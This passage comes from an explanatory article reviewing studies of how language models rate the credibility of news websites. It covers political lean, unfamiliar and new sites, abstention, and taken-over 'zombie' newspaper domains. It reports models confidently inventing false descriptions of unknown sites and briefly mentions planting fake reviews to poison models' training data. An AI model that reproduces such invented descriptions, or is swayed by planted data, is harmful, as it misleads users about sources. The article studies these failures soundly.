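Suppose that two models each correlate at 0.50 with the experts and have nothing else in common. They should then correlate with each other at about 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.25. The actual average is 0.79. A partial correlation estimates how much agreement is left after removing the part that both models share with the experts:

(0.79 − 0.50 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.54 / 0.75 = 0.72.

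This is a rough calculation from averages, but the result is large. The models tend to rank sites in the same order as each other even when the experts rate those sites equally, so the models' ratings have something in common that isn't in the expert ratings.

Models may well agree with each other because they learned from similar text. Yang and Menczer suggest that models condense descriptions of an outlet from their training data, and that different companies train on much of the same material. If many web pages repeat an outdated or unfair description, every model can learn it. Models may also share shortcuts, such as rating an outlet as reliable because it is famous or has "gazette" in its web address. Their explanations for high ratings often mention that the outlet is well established.

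A model that differs from the experts may not be wrong, since the expert scale relies partly on predicted scores and has errors too. If the scale correlated at 0.85 with an ideal assessment, for example, a model that correlates at 0.50 with the scale might correlate at about 0.59 with the ideal (0.50 / 0.85). The models could also have picked up accurate information that the raters missed. The correlations alone don't separate these possibilities from model error.

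A second model's agreement only weakly confirms the first model's label. Yang and Menczer point out that someone could publish fake reviews of news sites for models to learn from. Models trained on the same web pages might then all make the same mistake.

### Clear cases and the middle band

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea than a correlation can of which outlets models and experts rate differently. The researchers started with 7,715 English-language news sites, but many had closed or blocked automatic downloads, and the final comparison covers 2,286. NewsGuard considers 1,188 of these reliable and 1,098 unreliable. Six models read the text of each homepage and chose one of the same two labels.

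The main results therefore don't come from memory alone, but the researchers also tested the models with only the address. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 from the address and 0.86 with the homepage, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. The homepage helped GPT-4o mini so little that it may have been relying mostly on memory in both cases.

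The models identified between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They were worse at recognising reliable sites. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of the reliable sites, and Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model from 2025, rejected 35%.

Those false alarms matter because an agent will usually encounter many more reliable news sites than unreliable ones. Suppose 10 of 100 search results come from unreliable sites, and a model flags 9 of them and 35% of the other 90. It flags about 40 results, and more than three-quarters of its warnings are wrong.

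MBFC rates the credibility of 916 of the sites as low, medium or high. The models often matched its low and high ratings more than 90% of the time, but they differed from each other on the medium outlets. GPT-4o mini called 75% of these unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash divided them more evenly.

A model that has only two labels to choose from doesn't plainly contradict MBFC when it calls an outlet that MBFC rates medium unreliable. The practical problem is that two agents built on different models could treat the same outlet in opposite ways without either making an obvious mistake.

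The agreement among professional raters doesn't extend to every careful reader. Loru and colleagues also asked 50 people to assess Italian news sites by a fixed procedure, which included browsing the homepage and up to two articles. On the 27 sites in the comparison, their verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. An agent built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps and identified all the unreliable sites, but it had trouble with the reliable ones, as did the models in the main test.

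### Partisan instructions and a leftward lean

Yang and Menczer also tested whether politics affects the ratings. They used 2,683 sites whose audiences' politics other researchers had estimated from Twitter accounts matched to American voter registrations. Each model rated the sites in its default state and again when told to identify as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican. Yang and Menczer subtracted the expert score from each rating and compared the differences for left-leaning and right-leaning sites.

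| Instruction | Result across the nine models |
|---|---|
| None | 7 favoured left-leaning sites, 2 showed no significant lean |
| Democrat | 8 favoured left-leaning sites |
| Independent | 4 favoured left-leaning sites, 5 showed no significant lean |
| Republican | 9 favoured right-leaning sites |

Every model's ratings were closer to the experts' with the Independent instruction than with no instruction. This improvement is easy to make, but it also shows how easily a label from memory can change. The ratings might shift in the same way if an agent's instructions include a user profile that mentions a party, although Yang and Menczer tested only a direct instruction to the model.

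They report the leans as t-statistics, which show how confidently one can rule out chance. With thousands of sites, even a small lean can produce a large t-statistic, so the results are good evidence of the direction of the lean but not of its size.

Loru and colleagues found a lean in the same direction when they used NewsGuard as the standard. They repeatedly drew 40 sites from each combination of political and reliability labels, so that a surplus of unreliable right-wing sites couldn't distort the comparison. Among sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones.

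### Do the models lean, or the raters, or the outlets?

Loru and colleagues attribute the fault to the models, but not to a political preference. In the training data, extreme right-wing language and false claims may often appear together, so a model may come to treat the language itself as a sign of unreliability. For sites they rejected, the models often listed "trump", "biden" and "deep state" among the homepage words that had determined their verdict, but a reliable conservative newspaper uses the first two every day.

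The raters are another possible source. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) had three models rate 27 American outlets. They compared the ratings with MBFC's scores for factual reporting and with a YouGov survey of how much Democrats, Independents and Republicans trust each outlet. The table shows the rank correlations.

| | MBFC | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
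|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| MBFC | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

MBFC's ratings agree well with the views of Democrats and Independents. Their correlation with Republicans' views is negative, but it isn't statistically significant with so few outlets. Neves and colleagues argue that a model may seem to lean left only because it is close to the experts, who are closer to the left.

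That could explain their own results, but not those of Yang and Menczer, who subtracted the expert score before looking for a lean. Their test therefore measured only the lean that models add to the experts' ratings. A model that copied the experts perfectly would have shown none, whatever the experts' politics.

Some evidence suggests that the raters aren't just expressing one party's preferences. MBFC agrees with Independents slightly more than with Democrats. Ad Fontes, which uses politically mixed panels, gives Fox News and Breitbart almost the same scores as NewsGuard does. Yang and Menczer cite an experiment by Pennycook and Rand in which people rated news sources in line with their own politics, but the combined ratings of both sides correlated strongly with those of experts. This makes it more likely that the outlets really differ in quality, at least in the samples researchers use.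 In Yang and Menczer's data, left-leaning sites have higher expert scores on average.

Even so, an average difference between left- and right-leaning outlets wouldn't justify marking down a particular right-leaning outlet that passes an individual assessment. Loru and colleagues report that models do this, which is an error unless NewsGuard has rated those outlets too generously.

Part of the lean could also arise if models exaggerate the differences between expert scores. For example, a model might turn a score of 0.8 into 0.9 and a score of 0.5 into 0.4, raising good scores and lowering poor ones. If left-leaning outlets have better expert scores on average, the model's ratings will appear to favour the left even if political leaning has no effect on them. Neves and colleagues found that their models' ratings were more spread out than MBFC's. Loru and colleagues avoided much of this problem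 by drawing equal samples of right-leaning and left-leaning sites with the same NewsGuard verdict.

The models tested so far probably add some leftward lean of their own, since two studies found it with different expert standards and different methods. It is unclear how large that lean is and whether the raters lean as well. To find out, researchers would have to check the accuracy of a large sample of articles without knowing where each one appeared.

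In the table, GPT-OSS correlates at 0.80 with MBFC but at only 0.14 with Independents, even though MBFC and Independents correlate at 0.77. If GPT-OSS had ranked the outlets in the same order for both comparisons, its correlation with Independents would have to be at least 0.24. The other two models also fall short of their minimums. This is probably because the models rated factual reporting for the comparison with MBFC and trustworthiness for the comparison with the survey, and ranked the outlets differently each time. A developer who wants to know about factual accuracy should ask about it specifically.

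### German and Bangladeshi outlets

Neves and colleagues also tested 20 German outlets. They prompted the models 480 times about each of their 47 outlets, using every combination of three models, two languages, two phrasings and four rating scales, with ten repetitions of each, for a total of 22,560 prompts. The choice of model mattered more than the language or the phrasing, which made little difference. Even with output randomness set to its minimum, Mixtral gave its most common answer 98% of the time and GPT-OSS 87%.

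For German outlets, the models' credibility ratings correlated with MBFC's at 0.86 to 0.93. These and the American correlations are far higher than the 0.50 that Yang and Menczer found, but the task was easier. The German and American public know these outlets well enough to answer survey questions about them. The researchers chose outlets that ranged from poor to excellent, and big differences in quality are easier to rank than small ones. The samples are also small, so a correlation of 0.80 across 27 outlets is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9.

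The models may also have memorised the answers. GPT-OSS mentioned MBFC 88 times in its explanations. MBFC publishes its ratings openly, whereas NewsGuard allowed Lin and colleagues to print only five of its scores, so MBFC's opinions are probably much more common in training data. A memorised MBFC rating can still be useful to an agent, but it is one organisation's opinion and only as recent as the training data.

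German readers disagree about reliability almost as much as Americans do. Ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) correlated at 0.86 with the ratings of people who largely agree with the mainstream media, and at −0.08 with the ratings of people who reject it.

Outlets' political leanings are much less controversial than their credibility. In Germany, the models' political labels correlated at 0.89 or more with those of every group in the survey, including people who reject the mainstream media. In the United States, Republicans' ratings correlated with MBFC's at 0.75 for political leaning but −0.47 for credibility. Hernandes and Corsi asked GPT-4 to place 5,877 sites on a seven-step scale from far left to far right, using only the domain name. It declined to place about two-thirds of them, but the placements it gave correlated with MBFC's at 0.89. They were on average less than a tenth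 of a step further left than MBFC's, and only one site was placed at the opposite extreme from MBFC's rating.

Some political labels are still disputed. GPT-4 called the Economist centre-right, MBFC calls it centrist, and two other services put it slightly to the left. Agreement was also weaker outside English-speaking countries. Even so, an agent that calls an outlet "right-leaning" from memory has more support from people of all parties than one that calls it "unreliable".

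The results from Bangladesh are less encouraging, but also less certain. Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, repeated much of Yang and Menczer's test with nine models and the country's 20 most popular news outlets. The models correlated with one another at 0.72 on average and with the experts at 0.45, which is nearly the same pattern as in Yang and Menczer's test.

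The experts were 32 people with a background in journalism or media studies, many of them students, and not professional raters with a published method. Their average scores all fell between 0.60 and 1.00, so there were few large differences for a model to detect. With 20 outlets and a measured correlation of 0.45, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between 0 and 0.74.

Prama and Islam also asked which party each outlet supported: the Awami League, its rival the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, or neither. The experts called 19 of the 20 independent. The models' answers differed from the experts' for between 10% and 80% of the outlets. Gemini 1.5 Flash did best, but it called all the outlets independent, which a model with no knowledge of Bangladesh could also have done. The options were also too narrow. The Daily Sangram has long had ties to Jamaat-e-Islami, an Islamist party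 that wasn't on the list, so anyone who didn't link the paper to either main party had to call it independent.

Six of the nine models gave higher credibility scores to outlets they associated with the Awami League. The party governed Bangladesh from 2009 until August 2024, so most of what these models had learned about the country's press probably dates from its time in power. The higher scores may reflect a lean towards the left, as Prama and Islam describe it, or towards whoever was in government, and twenty outlets are too few to tell which.

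### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025, and agents now use much more capable ones. The evidence so far doesn't suggest that more capable models' ratings are closer to the experts'. Larger models weren't consistently better in Yang and Menczer's test. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested 13 models, up to OpenAI's GPT-5, with 132 news sources from the combined expert list. They measured how far a model changed its answer to a factual question when a source contradicted it. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards the truth, but not at giving more weight to reliable sources.

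That is only indirect evidence about labels, because a model could know that a source is unreliable and fail to act on that knowledge. But it suggests that developers shouldn't assume the problem is gone in the latest release. Yang and Menczer's test is easy to repeat on a new model because it needs only a list of domain names and a short prompt.

### Which reliability labels are settled

Labels are best supported for well-known outlets at either end of the reliability scale. Raters with different methods agree that Reuters is reliable and that Natural News isn't, and the models usually agree with them. For such outlets, the premise that qualified judges would give the same label holds well enough for an agent to rely on it.

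Judging reliability from memory fails most clearly for outlets that MBFC rates "medium". That rating is a real finding, but a model that has to choose between "reliable" and "unreliable" can't express it, so the label depends on which model the developer uses. Allowing a label such as "mixed" would remove some of this disagreement. For partisan outlets, such as Common Dreams on the left and Breitbart on the right, the agent could state the political leaning from memory and look up the reliability, preferably from more than one rater.

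A model's score for an outlet that gets little coverage in English has little to support it, whether the score is high or low. There may be a well-informed local consensus about a newspaper in Dhaka, for example, but few international raters have recorded it.

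## Unfamiliar sources: recognising, guessing and declining to answer

Experts can agree on a label that a particular model never learned. A Lyme disease foundation or a small-town newspaper may have a good reputation among people familiar with it, but the argument for relying on memory also assumes that the model knows that reputation. This is hard to check from the model's answers, because models often label an unfamiliar site in the same format and with the same confidence as a familiar one like Reuters.

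### Four routes to a label

A model can reach a label in at least four ways:

- It recalls the right organisation and what people have written about it.
- It recalls a different organisation with a similar name.
- It infers what the site is from the words in the address.
- It has no information about the site and counts that as a sign of poor quality.

All nine models that Yang and Menczer tested rated reuters.com at least 0.9 out of 1 and described it as an established news organisation. They did much worse with aldf.com, the address of the American Lyme Disease Foundation.

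| Model | Rating | Organisation the model named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.8 | Animal Legal Defense Fund |
| GPT-4o | declined | – |
| GPT-4 | declined | – |
| o1-mini | 0.7 | American Lebanese Democratic Federation |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | declined | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.0 | Animal Legal Defense Fund |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | Animal Legal Defense Fund |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | Animal Legal Defense Fund |
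| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.8 | Animal Legal Defense Fund |

None of them named the Lyme disease foundation. Two of the models that chose the animal charity wrote the charity's real address, aldf.org, in their explanations. The Lebanese federation seems to have been invented to fit the initials. An agent that polled all nine models would get an average score of 0.82 and, among those that answered, a clear majority for the wrong organisation. The foundation may well deserve a score like that, but the models would then be right by luck.

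Training may reduce errors from missing knowledge more easily than errors from confusing similar entities. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) sorts the errors of 24 models by cause and separates missing knowledge from wrong knowledge, which includes such confusion. Most models made relatively few errors on the questions about missing knowledge, while their results on wrong knowledge varied widely. This pattern is plausible for websites too, because a model that mistakes one organisation for another has a relevant memory and so has less reason to abstain.

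Llama 3.3 took the third route, inference from the name, in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, a July 2026 study of how to rate new websites. It gave migrationcenter.co.uk a medium rating, writing that the site "appears to be" about immigration and visas and that the name suggested a focus on the UK. According to the study, that description is wrong, and MBFC rates the site low.

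Llama 3.3 rated gooddaytemple.com "low" by the fourth route, because it had no information about the site. Distrusting unknown sites is a reasonable policy for a cautious person, but a model that rates them all "low" will be right only about the bad ones, so its accuracy on them depends entirely on which sites the tester picked. The rating also hides the model's lack of information from any program that uses it. Such a program could look up a site marked "unknown", but will probably discard one marked "low".

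Gemma 3, a Google model, described the same site as the home of a charity in Temple City, California, that gives food and clothing to poor families and has four stars from the rating service Charity Navigator. According to the study, this is false. Gemma also rated quantisophy.com high, though MBFC rates it low, and described its owner as Dr. Laurent Balmès, a physicist who had traded volatility at Société Générale. Both descriptions are hallucinations of the most troublesome kind. Gemma probably started from the words in the address, as Llama did, but its answers contain no "appears to be" to warn the reader.

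The study also calls Llama's answer about bluegrassinstitute.org a hallucination, which seems unfair. Llama described the site as a think tank with a clear ideology and rated it low, while MBFC rates it high. The Bluegrass Institute is a free-market think tank in Kentucky. Llama identified the kind of organisation correctly, whether from memory or from the word "institute", but counted ideology against it more than MBFC did.

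### The case of witneygazette.com

Another of the study's examples is weak. The study attributes Llama 3.3's error on witneygazette.com to the assumption that it was a local news site, and describes it as a new site that MBFC rates high.

However, a real newspaper has that name. The British Newspaper Archive's *Witney Gazette and West Oxfordshire Advertiser* collection begins in 1882. ABC's *Witney Gazette* (2026), a record from the company that audits British newspaper circulation, lists the publisher Newsquest as the paper's owner and gives an average circulation of 1,703 copies an issue in 2025. Both this record and Newsquest's *Annual Statement to the Independent Press Standards Organisation* (2025) list the paper's website as witneygazette.co.uk, which has a different suffix from the address in the study.

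MBFC may have rated the newspaper, and the study may have recorded the wrong suffix. If so, Llama guessed the type of site correctly. A high rating would be plausible, since MBFC rates the *Oxford Mail*, another Newsquest title in the same county, "high" for factual reporting. But somebody else may own the .com address, in which case Llama made the same sort of mistake as the models that took aldf.com for aldf.org. We can't tell which explanation is right, so the example is poor evidence that guessing from names misleads models.

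Llama's reason for the rating is weak in either case. The model marked the site down for covering "a relatively narrow scope" of local news, sports and events, but scope has no bearing on whether a paper gets its facts right.

Explanations like these are only a rough guide to how a model chose its label. Wu and colleagues warn that a model's step-by-step explanation can look plausible without reflecting the information it used. A hesitant explanation probably means the label was a guess, but a confident one doesn't show that the model remembered anything.

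### Refusals and mistakes in the large audit

The models in Yang and Menczer's audit could decline to rate a site, so it gives a better idea of how often they rate sites they don't know. The researchers divided the 7,523 sites into ten equal groups by popularity in the Tranco ranking and counted how many each model rated in each group.

All nine models declined more often as the sites became less popular. Within each company's range, the larger models also declined more often than the smaller ones, even though larger models generally have more knowledge. If a larger model has knowledge of at least as many sites as a smaller one but rates fewer of them, the smaller one must be rating sites it has no knowledge of.

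Yang and Menczer picked 200 sites at random and read all nine models' explanations for each. They counted a clear error when a model linked the site to the wrong organisation, or when it failed to identify the site but rated it anyway. Smaller models made more of these errors than larger ones from the same company. Llama and Gemini models generally made more than OpenAI's, although OpenAI's o1-mini made the most of all. The Llama models also declined to rate sites least often, so many of their extra ratings may have been guesses.

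These counts are probably too low. An explanation such as "a local news website with moderate credibility" may be a pure guess but contain no clear error that a checker could mark. The sample is also fairly small. With 200 sites, a measured error rate of 20% could be off by five or six percentage points in either direction.

The pattern by size is a tendency and doesn't predict the answer for any one site. For aldf.com, GPT-4o mini named the wrong organisation while the two larger GPT-4 models declined, which fits the pattern. But Gemini 1.5 Flash declined while the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the site a perfect score, and all three sizes of Llama made the same mistake.

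### Why accuracy did not fall with popularity

Among the sites that the models rated, Yang and Menczer found no clear sign that ratings get worse as sites become more obscure. They don't explain the result, but there are several likely reasons.

Most importantly, declining removes the hardest cases from the accuracy score. Suppose a model knows 90 of 100 popular sites and 30 of 100 obscure ones, and rates the sites it knows equally well in both groups. If it declines to rate the others, it will look equally accurate in both groups, even though it can help with only a third as many obscure sites. If it has to rate all 200, it will have to guess for 10 popular sites and 70 obscure ones, and its accuracy will be lower for the obscure sites.

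This can't be the whole explanation, since the Llama models declined relatively little and showed no clear fall either. Correlations also depend on how much the sites in a group differ. If most popular sites are fairly good, a model has to detect small differences between them, while a group of obscure sites may include some terrible ones that are easy to rate. Guessing from the name may also help, because a site with an angry slogan in its address is probably unreliable.

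Another set of Yang and Menczer's figures fits this account. They calculated the correlations twice, once for the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated and once for all the sites that each model rated. The second calculation includes sites that some models declined to rate.

| Model | Sites rated by all nine | All sites the model rated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.62 |
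| GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| o1-mini | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.53 | 0.57 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4 did better on the larger set, while o1-mini and the smallest Llama, which made clear errors most often in their families, did not. So the extra ratings from the more selective models seem to reflect real knowledge. The wider spread of quality in the larger set may also have helped.

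This reassuring result depends on letting the model decline. Many agents can't decline because their instructions ask for a type or a score for every search result. The audit also covered only sites that were popular enough to appear in a ranking of 5.5 million and had an expert rating or a prediction based on one, so it can't show how models handle sites too obscure to be ranked or rated.

### Sites that are newer than the model

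New sites are the clearest case of missing knowledge, because a model can't have learned about a site that didn't exist when its training ended. The July 2026 study *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* tested whether a program could rate such sites from their articles without being told which site had published them.

The researchers collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites, 100 for each of MBFC's three levels of credibility. Their program never sees the name of the site. For each article, Llama 3.3 makes four judgements:

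- whether the article is factual, mixed or misleading, compared with what a Google search finds on the subject;
- whether it uses propaganda techniques, such as name-calling or appeals to fear;
- whether the headline matches the text;
- whether the article is politically biased.

The program then gives recent articles more weight than old ones, because a site can improve or decline:

weight = 1 / (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1).

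For example, the researchers had five articles from act.tv, one from 2025 and four from 2016. The newest has a weight of 1 and the others have 1/10 each, for a total of 1.4. The 2025 article therefore counts for 1/1.4, or about 71% of the result, and each of the others for about 7%. The program adds up the shares of factual articles, biased articles and so on, and passes them to a decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no tests) trained on other sites to assign MBFC's three ratings.

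The share of factual articles influenced the final rating most, followed by the share of articles without propaganda. Page design had no influence. Across the whole collection, the program matched MBFC's rating for 88% of sites when it weighted articles by date and 83% when it counted them all equally.

To test new material, the researchers set aside 60 sites, 20 for each level of credibility, whose articles all appeared after the release of Llama 3.3 in December 2024. They asked GPT-5.5, a much newer OpenAI model, to rate the sites from its own knowledge. Over repeated runs, it got an average of 55.7% right, or about 33 of the 60, while random guessing would average 20. The article-reading program got 55 right, or 92%, and none of its five errors confused low with high credibility.

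A gap of that size is unlikely to be chance, even with only 60 sites. But the comparison is only a partial test of unfamiliar sites, because 30 of the 60 were established sites, such as metro.co.uk, with new articles. The other 30 sites were new, but the December 2024 date comes from Llama 3.3, so GPT-5.5 may well have read about some of them in training. Both problems should have made the task easier for GPT-5.5, so its score on sites it didn't know could be lower. The study gives no separate score for the new sites.

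The researchers also tried an older method, by Mujahid and colleagues, in which a model answers questions about an outlet and a second program uses the answers to rate the outlet's factual accuracy. This method relies heavily on what the model already knows, and most of its errors were on the 30 new sites.

Other features of the comparison favour the article-reading program. Its decision tree was trained on 240 sites with MBFC labels, so it could learn where MBFC draws the line between "medium" and "high", while GPT-5.5 had no such examples. In a separate test on the wider collection, GPT-5.5 received each site's name and up to five of its articles, and still got only 58.9% right. So reading a few articles isn't enough by itself. The program's advantage probably also came from fact-checking by search, the larger number of articles and the training on MBFC's ratings. MBFC's label is also the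 only standard in the test, and all the articles are in English.

The program needs enough articles from a site to rate it reliably. In one round of testing it made 11 errors, none involving a site with eight or more articles. The collection had only one Fox News article, which was sound, and the program rated the outlet high where MBFC's label was low. It also misjudged act.tv's 2025 article, and the date weighting made the whole site's rating wrong because of that one mistake. The study therefore recommends using more than eight recent articles. This is sensible, but 11 errors are too few to establish a threshold, and sites with many articles may be easier to rate for other reasons.

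Checking eight articles takes 32 judgements by a model and at least eight web searches. An agent can't do that for every result on a page, but it could do it for an unknown site that an important answer depends on. A new site is unlikely to be in any rating database, so reading its articles may be the only way to check it.

### Why models answer when they should abstain

Part of the reason is how people word the question. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up 62,411 plausible names for things that don't exist, such as "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real names. They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six fairly small open models described the invented thing as if it were real 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, and 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed.

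"Rate the credibility of this website" is a question of the first kind, because it assumes there is something to rate. Jung and Gonen also compared the invented names with rare real ones, and concluded that models treat them similarly enough for the invented names to stand in for the rare ones. If so, the result should apply to real but obscure websites.

Gemma 3 12B answered 73.3% of the questions about invented things, while Llama 3.1 8B answered only 7.3%. Yet in Yang and Menczer's audit, which included the same Llama model, the Llama family declined less often than OpenAI's or Google's models. A model that usually declines questions about unfamiliar scientific terms may therefore still rate unfamiliar websites, perhaps because producing a number takes less knowledge than producing a definition.

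Larger models and models that reason before answering often did no better than small ones in Jung and Gonen's tests, which seems to conflict with Yang and Menczer's finding that larger models decline more. One likely reason is that Yang and Menczer's instructions gave the models an explicit way to decline, and larger models may be better at following such instructions.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) offer a more general explanation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They argue that models have become more accurate mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at distinguishing what they know from what they don't. If this holds for websites, a newer model would recognise more of them but still guess about many of the rest.

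A model can estimate its average accuracy well and still be unable to pick out its mistakes. Suppose it is 60% confident in every label and right about 60% of the sites. Its confidence matches its accuracy on average but doesn't help anyone decide which labels to check. Yona and colleagues measure the second, more useful ability as the chance that a model is more confident in a random right answer than in a random wrong one. A coin toss would score 0.5, and a model that was always more confident in its right answers would score 1. In the studies they reviewed, models mostly scored between 0.70 and 0.85 on questions of fact.

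In a simulation, a model with a score of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong has to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. Out of 100 answers, it would lose about 39 of the 75 it got right. At a score of 0.85 it would still lose about 28%, and the loss becomes negligible only at about 0.95 or higher. Companies don't want a chatbot that refuses half the questions it could have answered, so they release models that answer nearly everything.

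Evidence from inside models points the same way. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of questions that differ only in whether the thing they ask about is real, such as who wrote "Pride and Prejudice" and who wrote an invented novel. At each layer of a small model, they averaged its internal activity over 64 questions of each kind and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, *r*, which they scaled to length 1 and added to the model's activity *x* while it answered new questions:

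*x*′ = *x* + *m* × *r*.

With a positive *m* in the middle layers, the model abstained more often, both on questions about invented things and on questions about real things that it could have answered. With a negative *m* it abstained less. The direction seems to work like a general threshold for answering, and moving that threshold trades one kind of error for the other, as in the simulation. The experiment used models with only three or four billion parameters, so larger ones may separate the two kinds of question better.

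False descriptions of obscure things are also hard to catch, which makes it harder to train models not to produce them. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in each article to new subjects. They checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia. For articles one link from Bush, Wikipedia supported 94% of the claims and contradicted 2%. Six links away, it supported only 56% but still contradicted just 1%, and the other 43% could not be settled either way.

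An invented fact about an obscure subject is as hard to contradict as a true one. Saeed and Razniewski's figures therefore don't establish their suggestion that the model makes no more false claims about obscure subjects, and that there is only too little evidence to check its claims. For example, there is probably no web page showing that Gemma's Dr. Balmès doesn't own quantisophy.com, so a checker that looks only for contradictions would accept the description.

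An agent that withholds a correct source label can still look the site up, whereas a chatbot without search that withholds a correct answer leaves the user without it. Yona and colleagues make a similar point, that a model's sense of its own uncertainty should determine when it searches. A developer can therefore set a much stricter threshold for source labels than for answers, and can ask the model whether it recognises a site before asking for a rating. In Jung and Gonen's tests, asking about existence roughly halved the rate of invented answers, so the model would still rate some sites it doesn't recognise.

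## Sources that have changed, closed or been imitated

Asking a model whether it recognises a site helps with unfamiliar sources, but not when a source has changed since the version the model learned about, or when the page belongs to somebody else. A newspaper can close and its web address can pass to a stranger, or a government agency can rewrite a page without moving it. The model then gives a label that would have been right a few years ago or is right for a different site.

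### Old newspaper addresses with new owners

The *Ashland Daily Tidings*, a southern Oregon newspaper founded in 1876, stopped publishing in 2021, and its parent company closed in 2023, according to Ashland.news' *AI slop is already invading Oregon’s local journalism*. But new articles kept appearing under the paper's name at dailytidings.com. *Free press* (2024), an investigation by Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB), found that none of the site's supposed reporters was who the site claimed. Scammers had produced the articles with AI and put stolen names on some of them, including that of Joe Minihane, a British journalist who had been to Oregon once, on holiday. The site was still adding articles almost every day in January 2025, according to OPB's *The case of the zombie newspaper in Southern Oregon* (2025).

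A model that learned about dailytidings.com before the closure would probably describe it as a long-established local newspaper, which was accurate for most of the paper's history. A model trained after the takeover might well give the same answer, because most writing about the paper probably predates the takeover. The knowledge cut-off is therefore only the latest date that a model's label could reflect, and the label may describe the source as it was many years earlier.

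A newspaper can also survive a merger but lose its old web address to someone else. In Iowa, the *Clayton County Register* became part of a new paper, the *Times-Register*. Its old address, claytoncountyregister.com, then filled with investment articles that appear to be machine-written. Kennedy (2024), in *How a former Iowa newspaper’s name was hijacked to produce AI-generated clickbait*, cites a *Wired* investigation that found 30,845 articles there under one byline. The *Washington News-Reporter* in Georgia merged with two neighbouring papers and moved to a new address. Its former site, news-reporter.com, now carries posts on matcha tea and engagement rings, according to Twin Cities Business' *Zombie Newspaper Sites Rise from the Grave*.

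After a merger like this, an older model may still treat the newspaper's old address as reliable, though the paper has left it, and may not recognise the new one, where the real journalists now publish.

Some new owners keep part of the old site, which makes the change harder to notice. Minneapolis's *Southwest Journal* closed at the end of 2020, and a search-marketing company took over its site. The company left some of the paper's real articles online but put invented authors' names on them, according to Slashdot's *Zombie Newspaper Sites Rise from the Grave*. The new owners of TUAW, a defunct news site about Apple products, published what seem to be AI-generated articles under the names of former staff and replaced the archive with reworked versions of the old articles, according to 404 Media's *A Beloved Tech Blog TUAW Is Now Publishing AI Articles*. So an article from before the site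 closed may no longer be the text its author wrote.

People who try to manipulate search results have long bought expired addresses for their reputation, but AI has made it much cheaper to fill the sites with content. These sites can also get past the filters of large search companies. Futurism's *AI Killed the Radio Star* describes how Google News recommended an article from WECB.fm, the former address of a college radio station in Boston, to one of the magazine's staff. The headline alleged that the actor Richard Gere had become homeless. An agent that searches the web can't assume that the search engine has removed such sites.

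### An outlet sold while it was still publishing

An outlet that is still publishing can also change under new owners, usually more gradually. Red Ventures, a marketing company, bought the technology news site CNET in 2020. In late 2022, CNET began publishing financial articles written with AI, and later had to correct more than half of them. Wikipedia's volunteer editors, who keep a list rating the reliability of frequently cited sources, responded by rating CNET as generally reliable before October 2020, undecided for the next two years, and generally unreliable from November 2022. Ziff Davis, a media company, bought the site in 2024, which gives the editors a reason to review their ratings.

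A model trained mostly on older text would rate CNET as a reputable technology publication. That rating fits a CNET review from 2015 but, according to those editors, not an article from 2023. Even an up-to-date rating is too simple if it covers all of cnet.com, because the agent may be reading an article from any of these periods. The agent has to compare the article's date with the period the rating covers.

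The date weighting in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* suits an agent assessing a site as it is now. For an old article, the site's rating from when the article was published is more useful.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main public health agency of the United States, stated on its page about autism and vaccines that studies had found no link between them. The agency then replaced that statement, and the first key point on the page, *Autism and Vaccines*, became "The claim 'vaccines do not cause autism' is not an evidence-based claim". The page also states that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link.

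The science had not changed. Since 1998, researchers in seven countries have conducted 40 high-quality studies involving 5.6 million people and found no link between vaccines and autism, according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. Debra Houry, the CDC's former chief medical officer, told the outlet that the agency's scientists had no part in the change. In CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*, CDC officials said that political appointees in the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the CDC, had made the change without consulting the relevant staff.

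The page's new argument is that studies have not ruled out a link for vaccines given in the first year of life. No study can meet that standard, because a study can show only that any effect is too small to detect, not that it is exactly zero. The page acknowledges that official reviews found strong evidence of no association for the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, but then criticises the studies behind those reviews.

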